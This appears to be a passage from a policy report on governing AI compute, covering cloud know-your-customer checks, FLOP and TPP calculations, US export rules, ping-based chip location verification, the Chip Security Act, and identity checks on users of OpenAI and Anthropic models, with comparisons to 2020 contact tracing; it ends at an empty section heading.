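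Software can also change after people have agreed to use it. TraceTogether's users did not give their identity numbers in March 2020, but the government required them in an update three months later. Apple and Google could also change their exposure notification system, but the health authorities that used it could not.

Protection against reuse was strongest where the organisation that wanted the data could not change the software by itself. Singapore's government wrote the app, could decrypt its records and commanded the police. To get a central record of contacts, the Swiss government would have had to persuade Apple and Google to change their system and parliament to change the law.

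## Monitoring compute through cloud providers

In 2020, health authorities had to create contact records, which could then be misused. Companies that rent out AI chips already keep customer records for billing, so the debate over monitoring rented compute is mostly about what else they should find out and how much they should share with governments.

### What a provider knows already

A bill for rented compute shows who is paying, which chips they rented, how many and for how many hours. To run the data center, the provider also needs technical data, such as how heavily the chips are used, how much electricity they draw and how much data passes between them. Heim and colleagues note that providers often collect such data for billing, marketing and improving their service. Providers can collect all of this without reading the customer's code or training data.

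A cloud provider can infer the type of workload from the pattern of use. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model at the same time and constantly exchange updates to its parameters, so the traffic between them is heavy and regular. The load stays almost level, day and night, for weeks. A service that answers users' questions normally runs on many smaller groups of chips that exchange little data with each other, and its load rises and falls with users' daily activity. A provider that sees 10,000 chips working at a constant rate for three months, with little outside traffic, can reasonably suspect a training run.

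A provider that uses these patterns to judge whether a customer is training a model could still be wrong. A long scientific simulation can also keep many connected chips busy. In reinforcement learning, a model produces large numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work looks like inference even though it is part of training. A developer could also disguise a run by pausing it at night or adding dummy traffic, though this would slow the run and make it more expensive. Heim and colleagues list resistance to this kind of evasion among the problems that still need work. The provider also can't tell from the pattern what a model is for, because a chatbot and a model for designing viruses could produce identical bills.

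### From chip-hours to FLOP

The provider can estimate the amount of compute with a simple formula:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform up to about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but it spends part of the time waiting for data. The share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice is called utilisation, and 40% is realistic for a large run.

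90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7,776,000 seconds

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about three times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and less than a third of the revoked American one. The run would pass the European threshold after 29 days.

The provider can tell from the bill how many chips the customer used and for how many days, but not the utilisation. This hardly matters in this example, because even at 20% utilisation the total would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would matter for a customer with 4,000 chips, whose run would use about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 0.9 × 10^25 at 30%. The chips can also process 8-bit numbers at twice the speed, so a provider that does not know which format the customer uses could be wrong by a factor of two.

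If a developer spread the first run evenly over four providers, the error would be bigger. Each provider would see a customer using about 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The developer knows the total, but each provider can confirm only the part that ran on its own chips.

### The know-your-customer proposal

When Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, took up the idea of KYC for compute, American cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were before renting them advanced chips. Microsoft and some AI researchers had already suggested such a duty. Egan and Heim turned the suggestion into a scheme with five main parts:

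1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, high enough to affect only frontier developers, and revises it as training becomes more efficient. Providers apply it by converting the chip-hours on their bills.

2. The provider verifies the identity of customers who use more than the threshold. Egan and Heim add that the customer should have to be a genuine legal entity, so that an AI system could not rent chips for itself.

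3. The provider keeps records and looks for fraud.

4. It reports customers to the Commerce Department if they match a profile that the government has defined as high-risk.

5. The government can make the provider refuse a customer or cut off access.

A cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time, which is the main advantage of controlling rented compute rather than chip sales. Once a chip has left the country, the exporting government cannot get it back or control how its owner uses it. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers. They thought a ban would cost American providers business and encourage China to concentrate on its own chips, while targeted limits could apply to the few customers who used the most compute.

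They also argued that controlling access in this way "does not require privacy trade-offs", because the provider already knows how much compute each customer uses. This is true of the first part of the scheme but not of the others. A provider can count a customer's chips without knowing who owns the customer, and it has no commercial need to send the government reports. Looking for fraud also affects customers far below the threshold. If a company splits an order for 10,000 chips among 200 accounts, each account rents only 50. To link the accounts, the provider would have to compare payment details and network addresses across thousands of small customers, nearly all of them innocent.

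The US government tried to introduce part of this scheme. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained very capable models. Customer records would have included names, addresses, means of payment and the network addresses used to reach the service. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the record keeping to domestic customers, since a dangerous model could as easily come from an American company. The department had issued no final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The duty to identify customers came from a 2021 order, so the revocation removed the basis for only part of the proposal.

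Export law already put some pressure on data centres to check their customers. In February 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis advised operators in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* that the government expected due diligence from them in exchange for access to controlled chips.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, however, American export law did not stop a foreign data centre from renting its chips to a company that was not allowed to buy them. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion. In it, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules. BIS confirmed this in 2014. Some companies may have built a business on the gap. McQue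 (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It regulates exports of the chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The most important of these countries is China, which the rule defines to include Hong Kong. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely,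 and officials can infer it from a deliberate effort not to find out.

The duty continues after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Malaysia starts with local customers and later supplies a significant amount of compute to a company from Beijing, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even to those who had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which would make it hard for a data centre that depends on American chips to expand or replace its equipment.

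The rule counts a significant amount of compute as more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP). This is the export rules' measure of a chip's power: its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For the H100 and 16-bit numbers, the calculation is:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each number has half as many bits, so the TPP is the same. A customer can use up to 758 H100s before the data centre needs a licence. The limit is lower for faster chips, such as Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000 and a limit of 333 chips.

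TPP measures how fast a group of chips can work, while the European threshold applies to the total work done in training a model. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the American limit and still train a model that passes the European threshold. A limit on speed is easier to enforce because the operator can check it when signing the contract, without waiting for the customer's training run to finish.

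The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as one system. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two sites, it has 7.9 million TPP at each. The operator needs no licence if the sites are separate, but needs one if they are linked, because the total is then 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the compute they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. How the rule adds up different customers also matters, because ten unrelated Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit, although none would come near it alone. Morrison Foerster advise the industry to use the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027, to raise questions about how the rule adds up compute.

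### Which customers the operator has to identify

The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the embargoed countries, so a Singapore address does not clear a customer whose parent company is in Shenzhen. Because the rule also covers indirect access, an operator that rents to a reseller has to consider who the reseller's customers are.

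This is KYC for a different purpose from the one Egan and Heim intended. They wanted the government to know about everyone training a frontier model, partly because such a model might be dangerous whoever built it. The 2026 rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so the new licence requirement would not apply to an American developer training a dangerous model in a Texas data centre. But to find out which customers are Chinese, an operator abroad has to check who owns each of its large customers, most of which will have nothing to do with China.

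An exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest videos on a social network or products in an online shop, makes the operator's task harder. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. But they can run on the same chips as a chatbot, and a company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, develops both. An operator can find a customer's headquarters in public records, but not what the customer uses the chips for. It could accept the customer's word or look for clues in the pattern of use. If neither was good enough, it would have to ask to see the work itself, an intrusion that relying on billing data was supposed to avoid.

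### The costs in privacy

Very few private individuals rent 758 H100s, which would cost more than $13 million a year even at $2 an hour for each chip. The threshold therefore leaves out nearly all of the public, which no contact tracing app could do. Most of what the checks reveal is commercial: who is renting, how much they rent and who owns them. This information can still be valuable to competitors, who may infer from a sudden rise in a developer's chip-hours that a new model is coming, months before it is announced. The records also contain some personal data, because the ultimate owners of a private company are people.

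Governments have begun to ask for customer lists. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) agreed to consider exports of some chips to China and Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal. These chips, which include Nvidia's H200, have a total processing performance below 21,000. In return, the company receiving the chips must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep out prohibited remote users. The applicant must also list any remote users who are located in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is. BIS and other agencies then use the application to decide whether to grant the licence. The list shows officials which Chinese companies depend on which data centre, and this would also interest trade negotiators and intelligence officers. In Singapore, the police obtained contact tracing data under a general power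 that the minister had forgotten. Anyone who promises that only export officials will use a customer list has to check for similar powers first.

Foreign data centres will have to investigate customers, most of whom live under governments that had no say in the rule. The new rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that smugglers will divert them. American companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files certain reports. A Brazilian company that wants the same chips for its own data centre has to wait for a decision in Washington. Its government cannot easily protect it, because the Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

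In Europe, an operator also needs a legal basis for collecting personal data about a customer's owners. Under European data protection law, a legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or member state law. An operator that checks owners because of an American rule would need another basis, such as its legitimate interest in being able to buy chips.

False alarms are another cost. Suppose a provider handles 2,000 large jobs in a year, of which 20 are training runs that the customers should have reported and did not. A program that looks at patterns of use catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other jobs:

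20 × 0.9 = 18 correct alarms

1,980 × 0.02 ≈ 40 false alarms

More than two-thirds of the alarms would be false, even though the program judges 98% of the honest jobs correctly. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever violations are rare. Someone who received a mistaken warning from a contact tracing app might stay at home unnecessarily for ten days. A company flagged by mistake may have to show the provider its code to clear itself, or lose access to its chips in the middle of a run. The provider should therefore ask the company about an alarm before reporting or disconnecting it.

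Mistakes about ownership are harder to measure because they may go unrecorded. The licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, but the due diligence covers any ownership or control. An operator might discover that a Chinese fund owns 5% of a start-up headquartered in Jakarta, Indonesia, which this part of the rule may not restrict. But if the operator accepts the start-up and has misjudged its ownership, it risks its own supply of chips. If it refuses, it loses only one customer. It doesn't have to give the start-up a reason, and no official will review the decision.

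### Records with the provider or with the government

Heim and colleagues separate record keeping from reporting, so a government can require providers to keep records without requiring them to report everything they record. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would keep the details of most customers to themselves, and the government would learn only about those who matched a high-risk profile. The alternative is for every provider to regularly send the identity and compute use of its large customers to a government database.

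Leaving the records with the providers limits the damage from a theft, because each provider knows only its own customers. An official also has to ask for a particular record, and the provider can object. A central database would give anyone who broke into it a list of the world's main AI developers, with the size and timing of their training runs. A later government could search it for any purpose the law then allowed, without asking the providers again.

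But cloud providers have conflicts of interest. Google rents compute to the AI company Anthropic and also develops competing models, so it could watch a rival's use of compute. A provider that reports a large customer may also lose that customer's business. Banks face the same conflict when they check for money laundering, which is why regulators inspect their records, and a KYC scheme for compute would need inspections too. Inspections would be least useful where the developer owns the data centre, because there would be no bills to check. Heim and colleagues want the KYC duties to cover such internal use as well.

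A government database would also show the total compute used by a developer that splits its work among several providers, each of which can see only its own share. Egan and Heim wanted providers to work together to prevent this kind of evasion. They asked the government for guidance on how to share information without breaking competition law, since rival companies that exchange customer details can also use them to fix prices or divide the market.

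A government that wants only national statistics, such as how much compute its industry uses for training, could get them by secure aggregation, which Apple and Google used to count exposure warnings. This method would not help with enforcement, because officials need to know which developer has passed 10^25 FLOP.

For that purpose, the government needs each large customer's legal identity, ultimate owner and chip-hours. It needs data on electricity and network traffic, which reveals more about how a developer works, only if there is a reason to doubt a particular customer. Providers could keep that data for a fixed period and then delete it. The accuracy of the total would still depend on the checks on ownership. If a developer rented through four shell companies and concealed its control of them, the database would list four medium-sized customers instead of one large one.

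## Checking where AI chips are

A cloud provider's records cover only the chips in its own data centres, so they omit any that smugglers diverted on the way. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* gives an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from known schemes. A chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can redirect it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal that sent more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Some American politicians and researchers therefore want exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

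### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification narrows down where a chip can be by timing its signed replies to servers at known locations. IAPS's 2024 proposal *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommended this method over GPS. GPS is much more precise, but a smuggler can fake its signals more easily.

Suppose a data centre in Singapore buys a chip, and a trusted server stands elsewhere in the city.

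1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.

2. The chip signs the number with a private key that the manufacturer sealed inside it, and sends the signature back.

3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the matching public key. Nobody could have prepared the signature earlier, because nobody knew the number.

4. The server halves the round-trip time, since the signal travelled both ways, and multiplies the result by the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled. This gives the chip's maximum distance.

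If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the calculation is:

10 ms ÷ 2 = 5 ms each way

0.005 s × 300,000 km/s = 1,500 km at the speed of light

0.005 s × 200,000 km/s = 1,000 km through optical fibre

The lower figure holds only if the signal travelled entirely through ordinary fibre. A smuggler could use a microwave link, which carries signals at almost the speed of light, so only the 1,500 km limit is guaranteed. The real distance is usually much shorter, because the chip needs time to sign and cables rarely run straight.

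The chip must therefore be within 1,500 km of Singapore. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km away, so the chip is not there, but it could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. If servers in other cities also test the chip, each test places it within a circle around that city, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

Each extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 150 km to the radius, so the method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a server there would have to reply in less than 0.9 milliseconds to rule China out. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Light would take about 0.2 milliseconds to travel that distance and back.

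A chip can delay its reply to seem farther away than it is, but it cannot seem nearer. A smuggler who left an ordinary computer in Singapore to pass the server's challenges on to a chip in Shenzhen would fail the test, because the trip to Shenzhen and back takes at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy, so the server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time.

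The smuggler could extract the chip's private key and copy it to the computer in Singapore, which would then answer every challenge on time. If every chip has its own key, the smuggler would have to do this for each one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, and compares this to the standard international nuclear inspectors use. But inspectors would have to examine the chip to find such evidence, and they can't reach it in Shenzhen, though an inspector in Singapore could still notice that it was missing.

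Disconnecting the chip is easier. A chip that stops replying may be in China, but it may also be broken, in a warehouse, or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security.

Even a perfectly accurate location check does not show who is using the chip. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press notes that a chip in Singapore could be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone, and the US rule of November 2026 covers rented chips separately. It is a weaker objection to using location checks to find chips that someone has physically moved.

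### The CSET study

The most thorough assessment of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares site visits, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation included GPS, timed replies, and a method that estimates a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

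A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only site visits and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two methods would find per dollar. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner that site visits did not find more per dollar in any of them. With so many scenarios, the result is unlikely to depend on a single guess about costs or smuggling, but it does depend on the researchers' model, and a simulation cannot show how real smugglers would respond.

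CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial" and expects two benefits. BIS could investigate any chip that turns up in the wrong place or cannot prove that it is in the right one. Smugglers would also have to spend money on evading the checks, which might deter some of them, though Feldgoise thinks nobody can know how many. CSET warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends a central ping-based system, with site visits to follow up leads, and time for companies to test their own methods before BIS makes any method compulsory.

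### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that it covered the chips in two export control categories for advanced computing, and required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Rehman quotes its main provisions:

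- The Commerce Department must start requiring security mechanisms for exported chips within a year of the bill becoming law. The original bill allowed 180 days. The department chooses the mechanism, and site inspections would be enough, so the law might never require timed replies.

- The department must also make a rule within a year that requires a report to BIS whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would have a reasonable time to repair a fault first. A smuggler could therefore not avoid suspicion just by disconnecting the chip.

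- The department has two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they could be four years away.

- The department may keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip that the law covers, but does not have to.

Congress was close to passing some version of the bill in early December 2026. It is one of three export control measures that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and that they expected to release the full text within days. Until they do, the March version is only a guide to what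 the law will require. China had already denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association's doubts about feasibility conflict with the account of Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill. Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. The account therefore depends on the word of Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

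Nvidia's own product supports him, however. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a free service that helps data centres monitor their chips. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the service was optional and could indicate which country a chip was in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that it uses communication delays as well as data from the servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips and that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use it. Nvidia did not give a start date or explain what would happen to a company that refused.

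A leading manufacturer is about to make its own version compulsory, so it is hard to call the technology infeasible. The association's other complaint, that nobody has tested it, is still partly fair. Data centres that installed the software voluntarily had little reason to cheat, so their experience does not show how well it resists smugglers. According to Nvidia's developer site, only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations also support attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its own identity and condition. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, does not.

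Industry and supporters also disagree about how the bill would affect sales. CAIS Action Fund, a group campaigning for the bill, argues that without location checks the government must either restrict exports broadly, which drives customers to Chinese chips, or approve exports and accept smuggling. With the checks, the group argues, the government could safely approve more exports. This depends on foreign customers still wanting chips that report to an American company or agency, and China's reaction to the H20 is a reason to doubt that they will.

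### The H20 and the fear of backdoors

The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with export limits. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the chip, according to Fortune (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way of getting into a device or controlling it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited a proposal in Congress for tracking in exported chips as a reason to distrust the H20, which was already on sale. It also cited American experts who had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

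Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. In August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also argued against building in a kill switch, a way to disable a chip remotely. Nvidia mainly argued that criminals and hostile states could find and use any such control. It gave the example of the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping the ability to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence made people trust the technology less. Nvidia distinguished these controls from optional software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

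The August statement is not an argument against every kind of location check. To prove its location, a chip only has to sign a number. It can do this openly, without giving anyone the power to switch it off. But buyers may struggle to confirm that a chip does nothing else, and a later update could add functions. Jaap-Henk Hoepman made the same complaint about the contact tracing system in Apple's and Google's phones. Foster also plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and the system would check the licence before a chip could connect. A government that could refuse to renew the licence would have something close to a kill switch. So Chinese officials have some reason to fear that tracking will lead to control, though this is not evidence that the H20 had a backdoor.

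Secret tracking makes such assurances harder to believe. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the report. The trackers were in the shipments, not in the chips themselves, so they do not contradict Nvidia's denial about the chips, but that distinction might do little to reassure a foreign buyer.

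Nvidia's new requirement also weakens the distinction it made in 2025. Neoclouds will know that Fleet Intelligence is running and can read the source code of the program on their machines, but they will no longer be able to refuse it and keep buying Nvidia's chips.

### How little could a location check disclose?

The location of a chip in a data centre reveals almost nothing about any individual, but it can be a commercial or military secret. Besides location, Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia data on each chip's power use, temperature, errors and workload. Nvidia says it collects only data about the machines, which would leave out customers' code. Even so, the workload data could reveal a large training run, as a cloud provider's records can.

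To enforce export law, BIS needs to know only whether each chip is in a region where it is allowed to be. In a minimal design, the server would report the chip's serial number, the date, and a yes or no. BIS would ask for more only if the answer was no or the chip did not reply.

A yes or no can still reveal a lot if officials are free to change the question. Suppose they know that a chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore, an area of about 7 million square kilometres. If each further question halves the area, ten answers reduce it to about 7,000 square kilometres:

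7,000,000 ÷ 2^10 ≈ 6,800

The export licence should therefore fix the region in advance. A data centre could also hide its exact distance from the server by making its chips wait before replying. If a chip next to the server always took 10 milliseconds to reply, the delay would show only that the chip was within 1,500 km. The chip's network address might still reveal its city, as it could for the phones that uploaded keys in 2020.

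The table shows what each party would hold in such a design and how it could abuse its position.

| Party | What it holds | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | The chips, with their private keys sealed inside | Extract a key and move the chip |
| Manufacturer | The master key that certifies each chip's public key | Certify a device that is not a real chip |
| Operator of the servers | Reply times and network addresses | Keep them to map where a customer's chips are |
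| BIS | Each chip's approved region, and a yes or no | Ask about smaller and smaller regions |

The manufacturer should not keep copies of the chips' private keys, because anyone who stole them could impersonate every chip. Each chip can instead generate its own key pair and send the manufacturer only the public key.

In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia makes the chips, certifies their keys, runs the service that checks their signatures and stores the results. It also sells the chips, so it may lose business by reporting a customer. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid such conflicts of interest. The third party would still rely on Nvidia's certificates, but Nvidia would no longer need to hold the logs. The third party could delete them after confirming each answer, except for records of failures that BIS was investigating.

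CAIS Action Fund says that ping-based checks protect privacy "without enabling government surveillance". That is plausible for a single check, which reveals nothing about the chip's work, but less certain for the whole system, because someone also has to know where each chip is supposed to be. CSET wants one organisation to track this for every chip, even if it changes hands several times, since smugglers exploit gaps between sellers. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Its register would show who owned the world's exported AI chips and roughly where they were, even if every check returned only a yes or no.

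The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep such a record itself. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an AI treaty. That might be a good use of the data, but foreign buyers would have supplied it for a different purpose.

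## Identity checks for users of AI models

A location check can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not who is using the model that runs on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to ask some users for a passport and a photograph of their face. Know-your-customer checks on rented compute mostly concern companies, but these identity checks also reach private individuals, so they bring back the concerns about personal privacy from the 2020 contact tracing dispute.

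### Checks on ordinary accounts

OpenAI began identity checks in April 2025 with organisations that use its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. An organisation could get access to more advanced models once someone had verified it with a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under its current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask for verification before a customer can use certain products, features or models. A business supplies its legal name and address and, on request, a registration number and proof that the applicant may act for it. An individual photographs an original government ID and may also have to take a selfie.

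Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Customers who fail keep the access they already had, but OpenAI's staff cannot override or explain the result. The page gives no reason for the one-account limit and has no information on who holds the documents or for how long. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the analyst firm Forrester guessed that OpenAI wanted to block developers from hostile countries and tie each developer to a single client.

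Anthropic added identity checks to its chatbot, Claude, in April 2026. A spokesperson said then that the checks applied to a small number of cases in which an account's activity suggested fraud or abuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). In June another spokesperson, Michael Aciman, described them as a way for users to appeal when Anthropic had flagged their accounts but not banned them, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists wider triggers. Users may see the request when they try to use "certain capabilities", during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons, so they cannot tell from the page whether Anthropic suspects them of anything.

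The user shows a physical ID to a camera and may have to take a selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects both and keeps them on its own systems. Anthropic does not copy the images, but its staff can look at them there, for example to review an appeal. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the full list of data from the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July. The list includes the ID number, the date of birth and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements of the face that a computer can compare with the photograph on the ID. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, this policy applies only to consumer accounts, and the checks are meant to keep the services safe and secure.

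Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep a user's data, such as a passport image, and Persona has to delete it within that limit. Neither the help page nor Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the limit, though the second page lists storage periods for chats and feedback.

The rules on disclosure are not entirely consistent either. According to the help page, identity data stays between the user, Anthropic and its contractors unless the law requires Anthropic to hand it over. The general privacy policy, as published by ConductAtlas, a site that compares versions of companies' policies, is looser. It lets Anthropic share personal data with the authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with illegal activity or enforce its own terms. The help page probably governs identity data because it is more specific, but it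 is easier to change than a policy. Even the help page's limits do not protect the data from legal demands like the one in Singapore.

### Access for security work

Both companies run separate programmes for people who look for weaknesses in computer systems. The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it comes from a defender or an attacker. An engineer who asks for code that exploits a flaw may want to prove to an employer that the flaw is dangerous, but a criminal could make the same request. The companies therefore block many such requests by default and relax the safeguards for users they have checked.

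OpenAI's Daybreak programme requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a hardware security key, a small device holding a private key that nobody can copy off it. The device also signs a statement identifying its hardware model, so that OpenAI can confirm the model is suitable. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID and know-your-customer screening. OpenAI refuses applicants under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. Large companies go through a separate process, and those approved for a specialised model called GPT-6 Cyber can reach it only from network addresses they have registered. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that identification reduces the risk of misuse, but that the company does not expect the checks to prevent all of it.

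Anthropic reorganised its own programme in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a photo ID, and organisations with their registration details. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and allows up to 75 users. Applicants need evidence of their work, such as professional certificates, and must confirm that they carry out background checks.

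- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, as well as pass the identity check. Passing the check does not guarantee access, because Anthropic also considers things that a name and a passport cannot establish. In another October version of the page, Anthropic says it considers whether a government could force an organisation to share its access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

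### What users objected to

Many complaints about Anthropic's checks concerned Persona. Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. The chat service Discord had chosen Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after similar complaints. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replied at the time that Thiel was not on the board and had no role in running the company. Her reply answers the complaint about Thiel's influence, but not the worry that someone might steal the images. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* mentions a security incident that left about 2,500 Persona files accessible, but does not explain how sensitive they were.

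People can change a stolen password but not their face. Illinois treats facial geometry as biometric data, and companies that collect it without proper consent risk penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook settled a case under this law for $650 million in 2021.

It is hard to know how many users object. A summary of a Reddit discussion, cited by Biometric Update, described the community as "overwhelmingly against" the new policy. But an AI system wrote the summary, and people who are content with a privacy policy seldom discuss it on Reddit.

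Developers raised a more practical objection in *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One argued that anyone can get another person to verify an organisation for them, so the checks mostly inconvenience honest customers. The developer wanted OpenAI to identify bad actors by their behaviour instead. Customers would then not have to show a passport, but OpenAI would have to monitor all of them more closely.

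Identity documents can also reveal more than the check requires. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that several holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after they verified their identity. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Its help page mentions bans for opening an account in an unsupported location, but a passport shows citizenship rather than residence.

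### The access ban of June 2026

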